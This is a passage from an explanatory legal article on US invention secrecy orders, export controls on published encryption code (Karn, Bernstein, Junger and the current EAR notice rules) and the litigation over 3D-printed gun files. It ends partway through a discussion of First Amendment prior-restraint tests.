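A loss is hard to prove because an inventor who cannot describe the invention to buyers will have no sales to cite as evidence. Defence agencies also told the committee's staff that they did not pay for an unused invention if the government was its only intended market. The committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

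Even a short secrecy order can harm an inventor. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was under one for about a year from March 1956. He told the committee that the order "totally ended" the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production.

### How many orders are in force?

The Federation of American Scientists publishes the Patent Office's figures on secrecy orders in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At the end of fiscal 2024, the latest year covered, 6,471 orders were in force. The Patent Office calls orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders.

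| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Less official sources give figures for fiscal 2025. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, puts the total at 6,543, with 18 orders on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since then, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 rescinded. These figures are at least consistent with the 2024 total.

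The total is growing because agencies impose more secrecy orders than they lift. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and none of the 356 applied to a private inventor, so the growth doesn't mean that agencies are restricting more outsiders.

### Two encryption devices in 1978

The best-known orders came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with the help of a National Science Foundation grant. A university-affiliated foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order, with no explanation of the danger, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal.

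Davida could hardly name the people who had received his technical report, as he was supposed to, because his department might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He later told the House committee that he worried about having to prove he had not leaked it.

The university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation for help, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. According to *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), the applicants never used the formal procedure, and the university administration's own contacts got the order lifted.

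Carl Nicolai and two co-inventors in the Seattle area had applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, and they received an order at about the same time as Davida. The NSA was divided, according to an internal history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Its research and communications security staff did not think the device should be secret, and one official noted that many unclassified systems already used the same technique. The operations staff disagreed.

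Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978 and granted the patent in February 1980. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the committee that the two cases showed "inadequate Government attention" to applying the law rather than a faulty law. He said that in Davida's case the NSA had tried to enforce a limit that others had already passed.

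That is a fair account of what went wrong inside the NSA, but it offers inventors little reassurance. Both reversals came after publicity, and no court ruled on either order. An inventor without the support of a university or a newspaper might have waited much longer for a reversal.

### Publishing instead of filing

Inman also said that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The Act gives the government no power over a paper whose author never seeks a patent. Even after filing, an inventor can publish until an order arrives, and Davida's took about six months. An order also doesn't stop a rival who independently works out the same invention and doesn't know about the order.

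An inventor who publishes first can still get a US patent, generally by filing within a year of publication. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 made it easier to disclose an invention first, especially abroad. Once an invention is published, an agency has little reason to seek a secrecy order, because adversaries can already read about it. But an inventor who publishes first can lose the chance to patent in China and parts of Europe, where grace periods are much stricter, so companies with foreign markets still have a strong reason to file before they publish.

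An inventor who avoids the Act is still subject to any secrecy contracts, the laws on classified information and the State Department's disputed authorisation requirement for military technical data.

After 1978 the NSA tried to cover the gap by asking cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication. By 1982 it had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, both of which it settled with the authors, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). In the group that proposed the system, only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that it would become compulsory. The NSA mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

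### Is the Act justified?

Supporters can argue that the Act restricts only a few dangerous inventions. About 50 of the 600,000 applications a year are placed under a secrecy order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Recent figures are higher, but even the 356 orders in 2024 were only about one for every 1,700 applications. Most orders go to government agencies and contractors, who expect secrecy. The patent lawyer Peter Rosenberg, whom the House committee quoted, defended the Act as self-preservation, arguing that a government must be able to suppress the details of destructive weapons, provided it pays for any damage.

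The critics' best point is that the criteria are secret. The only full list of sensitive subjects the government has released dates from 1971, and it includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. The inventor of a new raft would have had no reason to expect a secrecy order. Some of this secrecy is probably necessary, since a detailed list could show adversaries where to look. But Nestor points out that Britain has released a similar list from 2008 with few redactions, which makes it hard to see why the United States blacks out nearly all of its own.

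Inventors also have little chance of testing an order in court. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. In 2014 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force over an order that had since been lifted. They argued in part that the order had violated their freedom of speech, but the court refused to hear that claim because the restriction was over. The Damnjanovics settled for $63,000, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*.

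An inventor who sues while a secrecy order is in force has a live claim, but the government may be able to block it by invoking the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court. Courts have therefore largely not tested whether such an order is an unlawful prior restraint.

The small number of orders is a good argument for keeping the power, but it also weakens the case for so little review. Private inventors received an average of about 15 new orders a year from 2020 to 2024, few enough for a court with security-cleared judges to examine every one.

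## How did published encryption code gain its own rule?

Software is normally no longer subject to the EAR once it is published, but encryption software must also meet extra conditions. This exception dates from 1996, when the Commerce Department took over most encryption from the State Department. At first a programmer generally needed a licence to post encryption code on an open website. Today most programmers can post their source code without telling the government, and the rest only have to notify it by email.

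### A book and a diskette

In the early 1990s, the State Department treated most encryption software as a military item. The Munitions List covered software that could keep information secret, regardless of who wrote it or why. The government worried that foreign targets with good encryption would be harder for the NSA to spy on.

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains printed source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that they did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department told him it was a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

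Karn argued that the code was in the public domain. The government replied that the public-domain exclusion applied only to technical data, and that encryption software was a defence article in its own right, not technical data. On this view the program was equipment, so publishing it did not exempt it from the ITAR.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) ruled for the government. He held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the State Department's decision to treat the diskette as a defence article. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that the government controlled it because it could help foreigners encrypt messages, not because of any ideas it expressed. The restriction therefore only had to serve an important interest without limiting speech more than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the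 book or the internet. Richey declined to weigh this objection, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy.

Richey considered it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently because Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort. Someone would have to type it in or scan it. That extra work is a weak reason to expect much security from the rule, since a foreign intelligence service could easily have someone do it. The work was more likely to put off ordinary users.

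### Why the move to Commerce did not free the code

In November 1996, President Clinton (1996) ordered most encryption products moved to the Commerce Control List, after deciding that the Commerce Department could control them without harming national security. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) left only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List.

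The transfer could have ended controls on published encryption programs, because the EAR, unlike the ITAR, excluded published software as well as published information. The White House's *Executive Order 13026* prevented this by requiring Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", meaning what it can do, rather than for any information it might convey. The order also barred Commerce from treating such software as "technology".

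Commerce first applied this approach to key escrow software, which lets a third party hold a spare key to the user's messages. A rule dated 13 December (Federal Register, 1996) kept that software under the EAR even when it was publicly available. The main transfer followed on 30 December, when the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

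Under the new rules, putting encryption software on an open website counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign access. Printed source code was still exempt, but the government reserved the right to control printed code that people could easily scan. The transfer did not help Karn. An appeals court sent his case back because the rules had changed, and the Department of Commerce then told him that the encryption software on his diskette did not qualify for any exception to the licensing controls.

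### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a mathematical paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions that translated the code almost line by line. The State Department first told him he needed a licence to export any of these. After he sued, it said he needed one only for the code and the instructions.

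The State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he designed Snuffle, which turns a hash function into an encryption system, partly as a political argument against it. The source code he submitted did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

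A district court in California struck down the State Department's rules as applied to encryption software, and then the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one.

Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until someone converts it into machine-readable object code. She added that speech does not lose its protection just because it also does something useful.

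The licensing procedure was therefore a prior restraint, and it lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court requires. Officials had no firm criteria beyond national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a license could not go to court. Fletcher called the holding narrow because it did not treat all software as expressive or decide how strictly courts should review a better-designed rule.

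Judge Nelson, dissenting, regarded encryption source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He accepted that academics sometimes use it to explain ideas, but thought most people who export it want to protect messages. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, without striking them down for everyone. His description of how people use source code is reasonable for most encryption software, but it fits Snuffle badly, because the code Bernstein wanted to publish could not protect a message.

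The decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case (Hug 1999). Lawyers can still cite Fletcher's reasoning as persuasive, but it does not bind any court.

### Junger's course website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce put four of his five programs in category 5D002 of its control list, which covers encryption software. Three years after Karn's first request, the government still treated printed and electronic copies differently. Commerce let Junger export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it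 included 5D002 software.

Junger lost in the district court, which considered encryption source code too functional for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

That did not mean Junger could post the programs. Martin said a program's function still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The evidence before him did not settle this. Commerce had also changed its rules since the oral argument, so he sent the case back to the district court to consider the new rules.

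*Junger* is therefore binding precedent within the Sixth Circuit that source code is protected speech, but the court did not decide how much control that protection allows. Neither appeals court decided whether the government could justify a licence requirement that included strict deadlines and prompt judicial review. Both holdings concerned source code, not the object code that most users run.

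### From a licence to an email

On 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the government announced a new encryption policy. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. The policy's stated aims were to promote electronic commerce, protect privacy, and support law enforcement and national security. The timing suggests that the litigation may have contributed, but the stated aims do not establish that.

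The Bureau of Export Administration created a licence exception for published source code, partly to take account of open-source software development. A programmer could post code without a licence if it was freely available and nobody had to agree to pay a fee or royalty for selling products made with it. The programmer had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting.

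Because this was a licence exception, the code remained subject to the EAR, and people could not knowingly send it to the most heavily restricted countries. *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then removed certain public object code from the EAR. As a result, when BIS described the rules in June 2016, a compiled program could be outside the EAR even though its electronic source code was still subject to them. That September, BIS moved the source code provision to section 742.15(b), and the current version of that section puts qualifying source code outside the EAR too.

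The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), effective 29 March 2021, dropped the notice requirement for public source code, except for code that uses "non-standard cryptography". The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the change "a subtle but important win for free speech".

### What the rule says now

Section 734.7(b), in the August 2026 text on eCFR, keeps published 5D002 software subject to the EAR. Its only stated exception is for publicly available object code whose source code meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). Read alone, the paragraph seems to leave the source code itself subject to the EAR.

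The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, in a version dated February 2025, states that publicly available 5D002 source code is not subject to the EAR, provided that anyone who has to give notice does so. Section 734.17, as BIS amended it in 2021, likewise puts both the source code and its object code outside the EAR. These more specific provisions make clear the better reading of section 734.7(b), but BIS could reword that section to spare programmers some confusion.

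The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, still describes the email as a general condition for public source code, although the regulation now requires it only for non-standard cryptography. A programmer who follows the guidance will do nothing wrong but may send an unnecessary email.

The law firm alert *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains that non-standard cryptography generally means proprietary or unpublished methods. Methods that a recognised international standards body has adopted, or that have otherwise been published, fall outside the definition. Secret ciphers therefore require notice and published ones do not, regardless of their quality.

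### Posting two libraries

A developer in Denver has written a library that other programmers can use to encrypt files with AES, a standard cipher. She wants to put the source code on a public website.

1. She works out the classification. The library's main job is strong encryption, so she treats it as 5D002 software.
2. She checks that the cryptography is standard. It is, so she does not have to notify anyone.
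3. She posts the source code where anyone can get it and pass it on. She can still charge royalties on commercial products that people develop from it.

The library is then outside the EAR. A foreign company that builds the code into its own product does not have to count the code as controlled US content when working out whether the EAR apply to that product.

Her colleague has written a similar library around a cipher he invented himself and has never published. He also treats it as 5D002 software, but he has more to do:

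1. He emails the web address to BIS and to the government's encryption request coordinator, whose address is at the NSA. He can send each of them a copy of the code instead.
2. He posts the code. He does not have to wait for a reply, and neither agency can use the notice procedure to refuse permission.
3. If he gave a web address, he sends another email whenever the address changes, but not when he updates the code there. If he sent copies, he must send new ones each time he changes how the encryption works.

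If he skips the email, the code stays subject to the EAR even though anyone can download it. Making it available to people abroad is an export under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, so he may have exported it without a license.

It is safer to send the email before posting the code. He might argue that posting the code published the cipher, so it was no longer "unpublished" and he owed no notice. But the notice requirement applies only to public source code, so that argument would leave it with almost nothing to cover. His position would be better if he had already described the cipher fully in a journal article, because the method would have been public before the library was.

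### How object code follows source code

Users usually download a compiled program, not source code. If the Denver developer posts a compiled version of her library alongside the source, that version is also outside the EAR. Her colleague's compiled version is also outside the EAR once he has sent the notice for his source code.

If she keeps the source code secret, giving away the compiled library does not free it from export controls. Other software can be "published" without its source code. To use the usual licence exception, she would probably have to submit a classification request to BIS and wait 30 days.

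A free messaging app with built-in encryption may qualify as mass-market software under the less restrictive category 5D992. Section 734.7(b) does not mention that category, so once the developer has classified the app correctly, the ordinary rule for published software applies, even if the source code is secret. BIS expected most encryption libraries not to qualify, because the mass-market category excludes products whose primary function is information security.

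| What someone releases | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Printed source code | Outside |
| Public source code with standard cryptography | Outside, with no notice |
| Public source code with non-standard cryptography | Outside once the developer sends the notice |
| Public compiled program whose source code qualifies | Outside |
| Free mass-market app with secret source code | Outside after proper classification |
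| Other free 5D002 program with secret source code | Still subject to the EAR |

Using open-source code does not make a product public. If a company builds the Denver library into a program it sells only to banks, BIS treats the program as a new item, and the company has to assess the whole program.

### Knowledge without a veto

The notice gave the government the location of new encryption code but no power to stop its release. This avoided the faults that Fletcher found in the licensing system. No official had to approve the code, so there was no discretion to abuse, no decision to wait for and no refusal to challenge. A duty to notify still burdens speech somewhat, but far less than a licence requirement.

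The notice could not keep code from foreign users, who could download it as soon as the NSA could. At most, it saved the NSA some searching and gave its analysts an early look at unfamiliar methods. That is a reason to keep the notice for secret home-made ciphers and drop it for AES, which the agency can easily find on its own. A similar notice for AI model weights would not keep them from foreign users either.

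There is little public evidence about how useful the notices were. In its 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the change would cut notices about public encryption software by 80 per cent, which implies that only about a fifth involved non-standard cryptography. It did not say how many notices arrived each year, what the agencies learned from them or whether any led to further action. The bureau was willing to give up four-fifths of the notices, which suggests that it did not value those very highly.

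The burden is also hard to measure. BIS gave an average of an hour and a half per submission, but that figure covers paperwork for all 18 of its licence exceptions, many of which require more than an email with a web address. The notice was probably trivial for a large company. A hobbyist who had never heard of the rule faced a greater risk, because before 2021 someone could break export control law by posting a few hundred lines of standard encryption code without sending the email. The 80 per cent estimate counts only the notices that people sent, so it can't be used to work out how often that happened.

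## What did the dispute over 3D-printed gun files settle?

The dispute over 3D-printed gun files settled which agency controls most of them and which ones stay controlled after someone posts them online. It did not settle whether the First Amendment protects them. The dispute began in 2013, when the State Department told a Texas organisation to take its gun files off the internet. The Commerce Department later took over most such files and added section 734.7(c) to the EAR, which keeps a posted file controlled if it is ready to run on a machine that makes a gun.

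### The Liberator and the letter

Defense Distributed, which promotes access to guns, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. In May 2013 it released the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make mostly from plastic on a 3D printer. It also offered files for the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. Davis (2016) explained in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* that the lower receiver is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and that it normally carries the serial number. Someone who makes one at home can therefore buy the other parts anonymously and assemble a rifle that the police cannot trace.

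Americans could lawfully make these guns for themselves and share the files with each other. The State Department objected to Defense Distributed offering the files to the whole world.

On 8 May 2013 the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) wrote that Defense Distributed might have released technical data without authorisation. It told the organisation to remove the files and ask for a ruling on whether the ITAR covered them. By then people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times", according to a dissent in the same case. Defense Distributed took them down, but copies stayed on sites such as the Pirate Bay.

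The ITAR set a target of 45 days for such rulings, but DDTC took nearly two years to decide that most of the files needed a licence. In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, arguing that the government could not require people to get approval before publishing unclassified files. The department relied on its disputed view that posting technical data online is an export.

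### Temporary and permanent harm

The challengers asked for a preliminary injunction that would let them post files while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two votes to one.

Davis reasoned that if the court refused the injunction and the challengers later won, they would have temporarily lost their right to publish, but if it granted the injunction and the government later won, any files posted in the meantime would remain on foreign websites "essentially forever". Davis thought the possible permanent harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to speech. The Liberator files had already spread, but the challengers wanted to post new ones, including files that direct a computer-controlled milling machine to finish a metal lower receiver.

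This comparison favors the government because publication can almost never be undone. If a court weighs the harms without asking who is likely to win, the government will usually prevail whenever it claims a serious danger, even if its restriction is unlawful. Davis acknowledged that the legal questions were difficult but took no position on them.

Judge Jones dissented and would have ruled on the law. She argued that "export" ordinarily means sending goods abroad, so Congress had probably not authorised the State Department to license posts on American websites. She also thought it absurd to leave the internet out of the ITAR's definition of "public domain". She thought the design files differed from blueprints only in degree, because the user still had to supply software, a printer, materials and some skill. She added that the licensing system lacked the safeguards required of a prior restraint,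 since the department missed its deadlines and Congress had barred courts from reviewing its decisions on what counts as a defence article.

Jones pointed out that the department had previously described its powers differently. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, a State Department official had testified that the department did not review scientific information before general publication in the United States. According to Jones, the department had never before tried to enforce the export rules against someone for posting files on the internet.

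Besides untraceable rifles, the State Department feared that terrorists could carry a plastic pistol past metal detectors. It also wanted to protect relations with countries that have stricter gun laws. Jones replied that the Liberator needs a metal firing pin, but this is only a partial answer because a pin is much easier to hide than a pistol.

The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case. Judge Elrod, dissenting, called the restriction a "content-based prior restraint". The Justice Department opposed Supreme Court review in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), which cites a planned Commerce Department rule on firearms. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018, so the case went back to the trial court with the speech question still open.

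### A settlement and a lawsuit in Seattle

In April 2018 the government asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that 3D-printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it settled with the challengers. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that Defense Distributed could distribute the files immediately, and to write a letter authorising their publication online.

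The State Department had a reason for its abrupt change of position. In May 2018, it and the Commerce Department proposed moving most ordinary firearms out of the ITAR. Treating the plans for a rifle as military data would be strange after deciding that the rifle itself did not belong on the Munitions List. But the settlement would have released the files before the new rules were final, and the State Department had only just told a court how dangerous the files were.

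Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle. On 31 July 2018, after Defense Distributed had briefly put the files back online, Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the State Department's change. He extended the block in August. In November 2019 he set aside the change to the Munitions List and the letter. He found that the department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice before removing items from the list, and had not adequately explained its change of position. Because he ruled on how the department had acted, he did not decide whether people had a right to publish the files.

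### Most firearms move to Commerce

The two departments issued their final rules in January 2020. The State Department kept weapons on the Munitions List if they gave a critical military or intelligence advantage or performed an inherently military function. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) brought the rest under the EAR. Machine guns stayed under the ITAR, but ordinary pistols and semi-automatic rifles moved to the EAR, along with the files for making them.

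Senator Bob Menendez had tried to stop the change by placing a hold on the rules in February 2019 because of 3D-printed guns and the loss of congressional oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published*. After the rules came out, 22 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them, according to Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*. Everytown, a gun-control group, agreed that the Commerce rules were too weak.

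On 6 March 2020 a different federal judge in Seattle ordered the State Department to keep its existing restrictions on the files, but not those on the guns. For more than a year, the Commerce Department regulated exports of ordinary rifles while the State Department still regulated the posting of files to print them.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 27 April 2021 in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson and Whaley, 2021). Nelson's majority opinion, from which Whaley dissented, held that two statutes prevented courts from reviewing the move. According to the legal research service Midpage (2021), one bars review of the "designation" of items as defence articles, and the other exempts Commerce's export control functions from several provisions of the law people usually use to challenge agency rules.

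The first statute does not mention removing an item from the list, so the states could reasonably argue that a court may review a removal. The majority's reading gives the executive branch the same freedom to remove weapons from the Munitions List as to add them. Because of that reading, the Ninth Circuit never considered whether moving the files was wise or well explained.

According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the March 2020 order stayed in force until 26 May 2021. Before it ended, Everytown's *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D-Printed Firearms Files* (2021) urged the Biden administration to put the files back on the Munitions List with a new rule, warning that publication would undermine federal gun laws and spread illegal guns. The administration let the transfer go ahead, and DDTC announced on 1 June that it was in effect, according to Thompson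 Hine's *Transfer of 3D-Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021).

### What section 734.7(c) covers

Under the ordinary EAR rule, anyone could have freed a gun file from control by posting it on an open website. Section 734.7(c), which BIS added in the 2020 rule, prevents this for a small group of files. A file posted online stays subject to the EAR if it meets these conditions:

1. It is in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code.
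2. It is ready for a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment.
3. The equipment can use it to make a complete firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver.

The law firm alert *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations* says that posting such a file requires a BIS licence. The examples below all concern an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, because the ITAR still covers files for machine guns.

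Suppose a designer in Ohio writes G-code, a list of instructions for where a machine should move and how fast, to make a rifle's lower receiver. Anyone with the right mill and a block of metal can load the file and start cutting. The file meets every condition, so she needs a licence to post it on an open website. If the G-code made only a magazine or a trigger guard, the ordinary rule would apply, and posting it would count as publishing it.

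Her colleague posts an editable drawing of the same receiver, made with design software. Others can rotate it, measure it and change its dimensions, but a mill cannot run it until someone chooses the cutting tools and turns the shape into machine movements. Under the text of the rule, the drawing is not ready for the machine, so it counts as published and falls outside the EAR.

That result is less certain if ordinary software can convert the drawing with almost no help from the user. BIS could argue that such a file is effectively ready, and the rule's own examples support that argument. The rule names AMF as a covered format, even though an AMF file describes an object's shape and a program must still slice that shape into layers before most printers can make it. STL, which Davis described as typical for 3D printing, works in much the same way, so anyone posting an STL file of a receiver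 would be wise to assume that the rule covers it.

A printed book that gives every dimension of the receiver and full instructions for making it counts as published under the ordinary rule, because it is not an electronic file. This would be true even if the book printed the G-code line by line. Encryption code was treated similarly in the 1990s, when a printed copy was not controlled but the same code on a diskette was. But a reader who typed the G-code into a computer and posted it as a working file would need a licence.

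Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited the freedom to publish such a book to argue that controls on the files make little sense, because the same information can spread in other ways. The information can, but the rule is aimed at the convenience of a finished file. A skilled machinist can work from the book or the drawing, while the file also helps someone with a machine and very little skill. Davis made the same point when Jones said the world was already awash with small arms, replying that it was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns "with virtually no technical skill".

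Section 734.7(c) restricts much less than the State Department had claimed it could. DDTC's letter had covered drawings, rendered images and written instructions as well as files for printers. Under the rule, gun designers can publish any of these that are not ready to load into a machine.

### New Jersey's broader law

Export rules do not stop Americans from giving gun files to each other, so some states have passed their own laws. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it published printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute certain digital files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

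The law covers design files and other digital models that "may" be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or component. This includes files for minor parts that section 734.7(c) does not cover. It probably also includes many editable drawings, because the law does not require a file to be ready for the printer. The law covers fewer recipients than section 734.7(c), because it applies only to those in one state.

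The parties spent years arguing over where to hold the case. A Texas court transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was a mistake, but it no longer had the power to order the case back. The New Jersey court refused repeated requests to return it.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the court held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not code that is purely functional and has no expressive purpose or use. Courts must therefore look at the particular code. They should ask what type it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for and what, if anything, it expresses.

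Defense Distributed's complaint did not give enough detail to answer those questions. It listed file formats without identifying which of the more technical ones were design files or machine-ready files. It also claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, without showing how. The trial court had offered the challengers a chance to add facts, but they declined. They had argued that all computer code is protected expression, and a more detailed complaint might have shifted attention to what their own files do.

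In the Third Circuit's ruling, Krause applied the same test to all code and expressly declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects design files or machine-ready files, so a challenger with a better complaint could still win there. Commentators on both sides have overstated the ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) presents it as clearing the way for regulation, while *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, suggests that the court created a special rule for guns.

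The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed argues in its petition that the files are "mere information stores" that cannot make anything without equipment, materials and human judgement. It also argues that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit considered the function of source code only when asking how far the government could regulate it.

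The Supreme Court has shown some interest in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the court asked for a response in September 2026. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the court's docket did not yet show a decision on whether to hear the case.

California has also taken action against out-of-state sites that host gun files, according to Bearing Arms. Defense Distributed won a federal case in August 2026, but TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports that the case concerned federal rules on unfinished gun parts, not the files for making them.

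### The speech question and the copies online

More than thirteen years after DDTC's letter, no appeals court has finally decided whether gun files are protected speech. The Fifth Circuit relied on the balance of harms, the Ninth on its lack of power to review the transfer, and the Third on the inadequacy of the complaint. The State Department settled the original case before the trial court issued a final ruling. As a result, the department's claim that people need approval to post technical data is still untested for files that remain under the ITAR, such as those for machine guns. None of these courts decided whether section 734.7(c) is constitutional.

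If a court takes up that question, the government will have a rule that is easier to defend than its original one. Section 734.7(c) leaves people free to explain how a gun works, argue about its design and publish detailed plans. Its licence requirement applies to the files that automate the most and require the least understanding from the user. Jones's objections to the licensing system would still matter, because even a narrow prior restraint needs clear standards and prompt review by a court. She also warned that the government could extend the same reasoning to drones, cybersecurity and robots.

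Gun-control advocates have good reason to think the rule is too narrow to keep the files from foreigners. Copies of the Liberator files stayed online throughout the litigation, and by November 2015 people could also download designs for largely plastic six- and eight-shot handguns. An American licence requirement cannot remove files from a foreign website, and a foreign user can convert a lawful drawing into a machine file.

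The controls have still affected how Defense Distributed operates. From August to November 2018, while its online release was blocked, it mailed the files to customers on memory sticks and cards. It resumed online distribution in 2020, but now screens visitors and does not send files to people outside the United States or to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

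## How far does the First Amendment protect publishing technical information?

The First Amendment probably prevents the government from requiring a licence for most unclassified technical publications, but it gives little protection to someone who hands controlled data to a particular foreign buyer. The first point is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never ruled on an export licence for publishing, and the encryption and gun-file cases did not settle the question. The main authorities are a few appeals court decisions, mostly about private deals, and a series of warnings from the government's lawyers.

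### Two tests

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement that applies before anyone speaks or publishes. Courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards, because the public may never see what the government suppressed. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, by six votes to three. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Lawyers often treat his words as the test. The government could in theory meet it, for example if a newspaper planned to print the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

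Courts use a milder test, called intermediate scrutiny, for rules that affect speech but have some other aim. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government often wins under this test, as it did when Philip Karn challenged the export controls on his encryption diskette.

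In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, his lawyer, Cohn, argued that the ITAR censored speech about cryptography and had to pass stringent First Amendment tests. The government's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Hunger, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 1996) replied that the government controlled encryption software for its function, not its ideas, an argument that had succeeded against Karn. That argument works better for software than for prose. A program can scramble a message for someone who has never read the code, but a written explanation of a missile fin is useful only because it informs the reader.

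### What a licensing system must include

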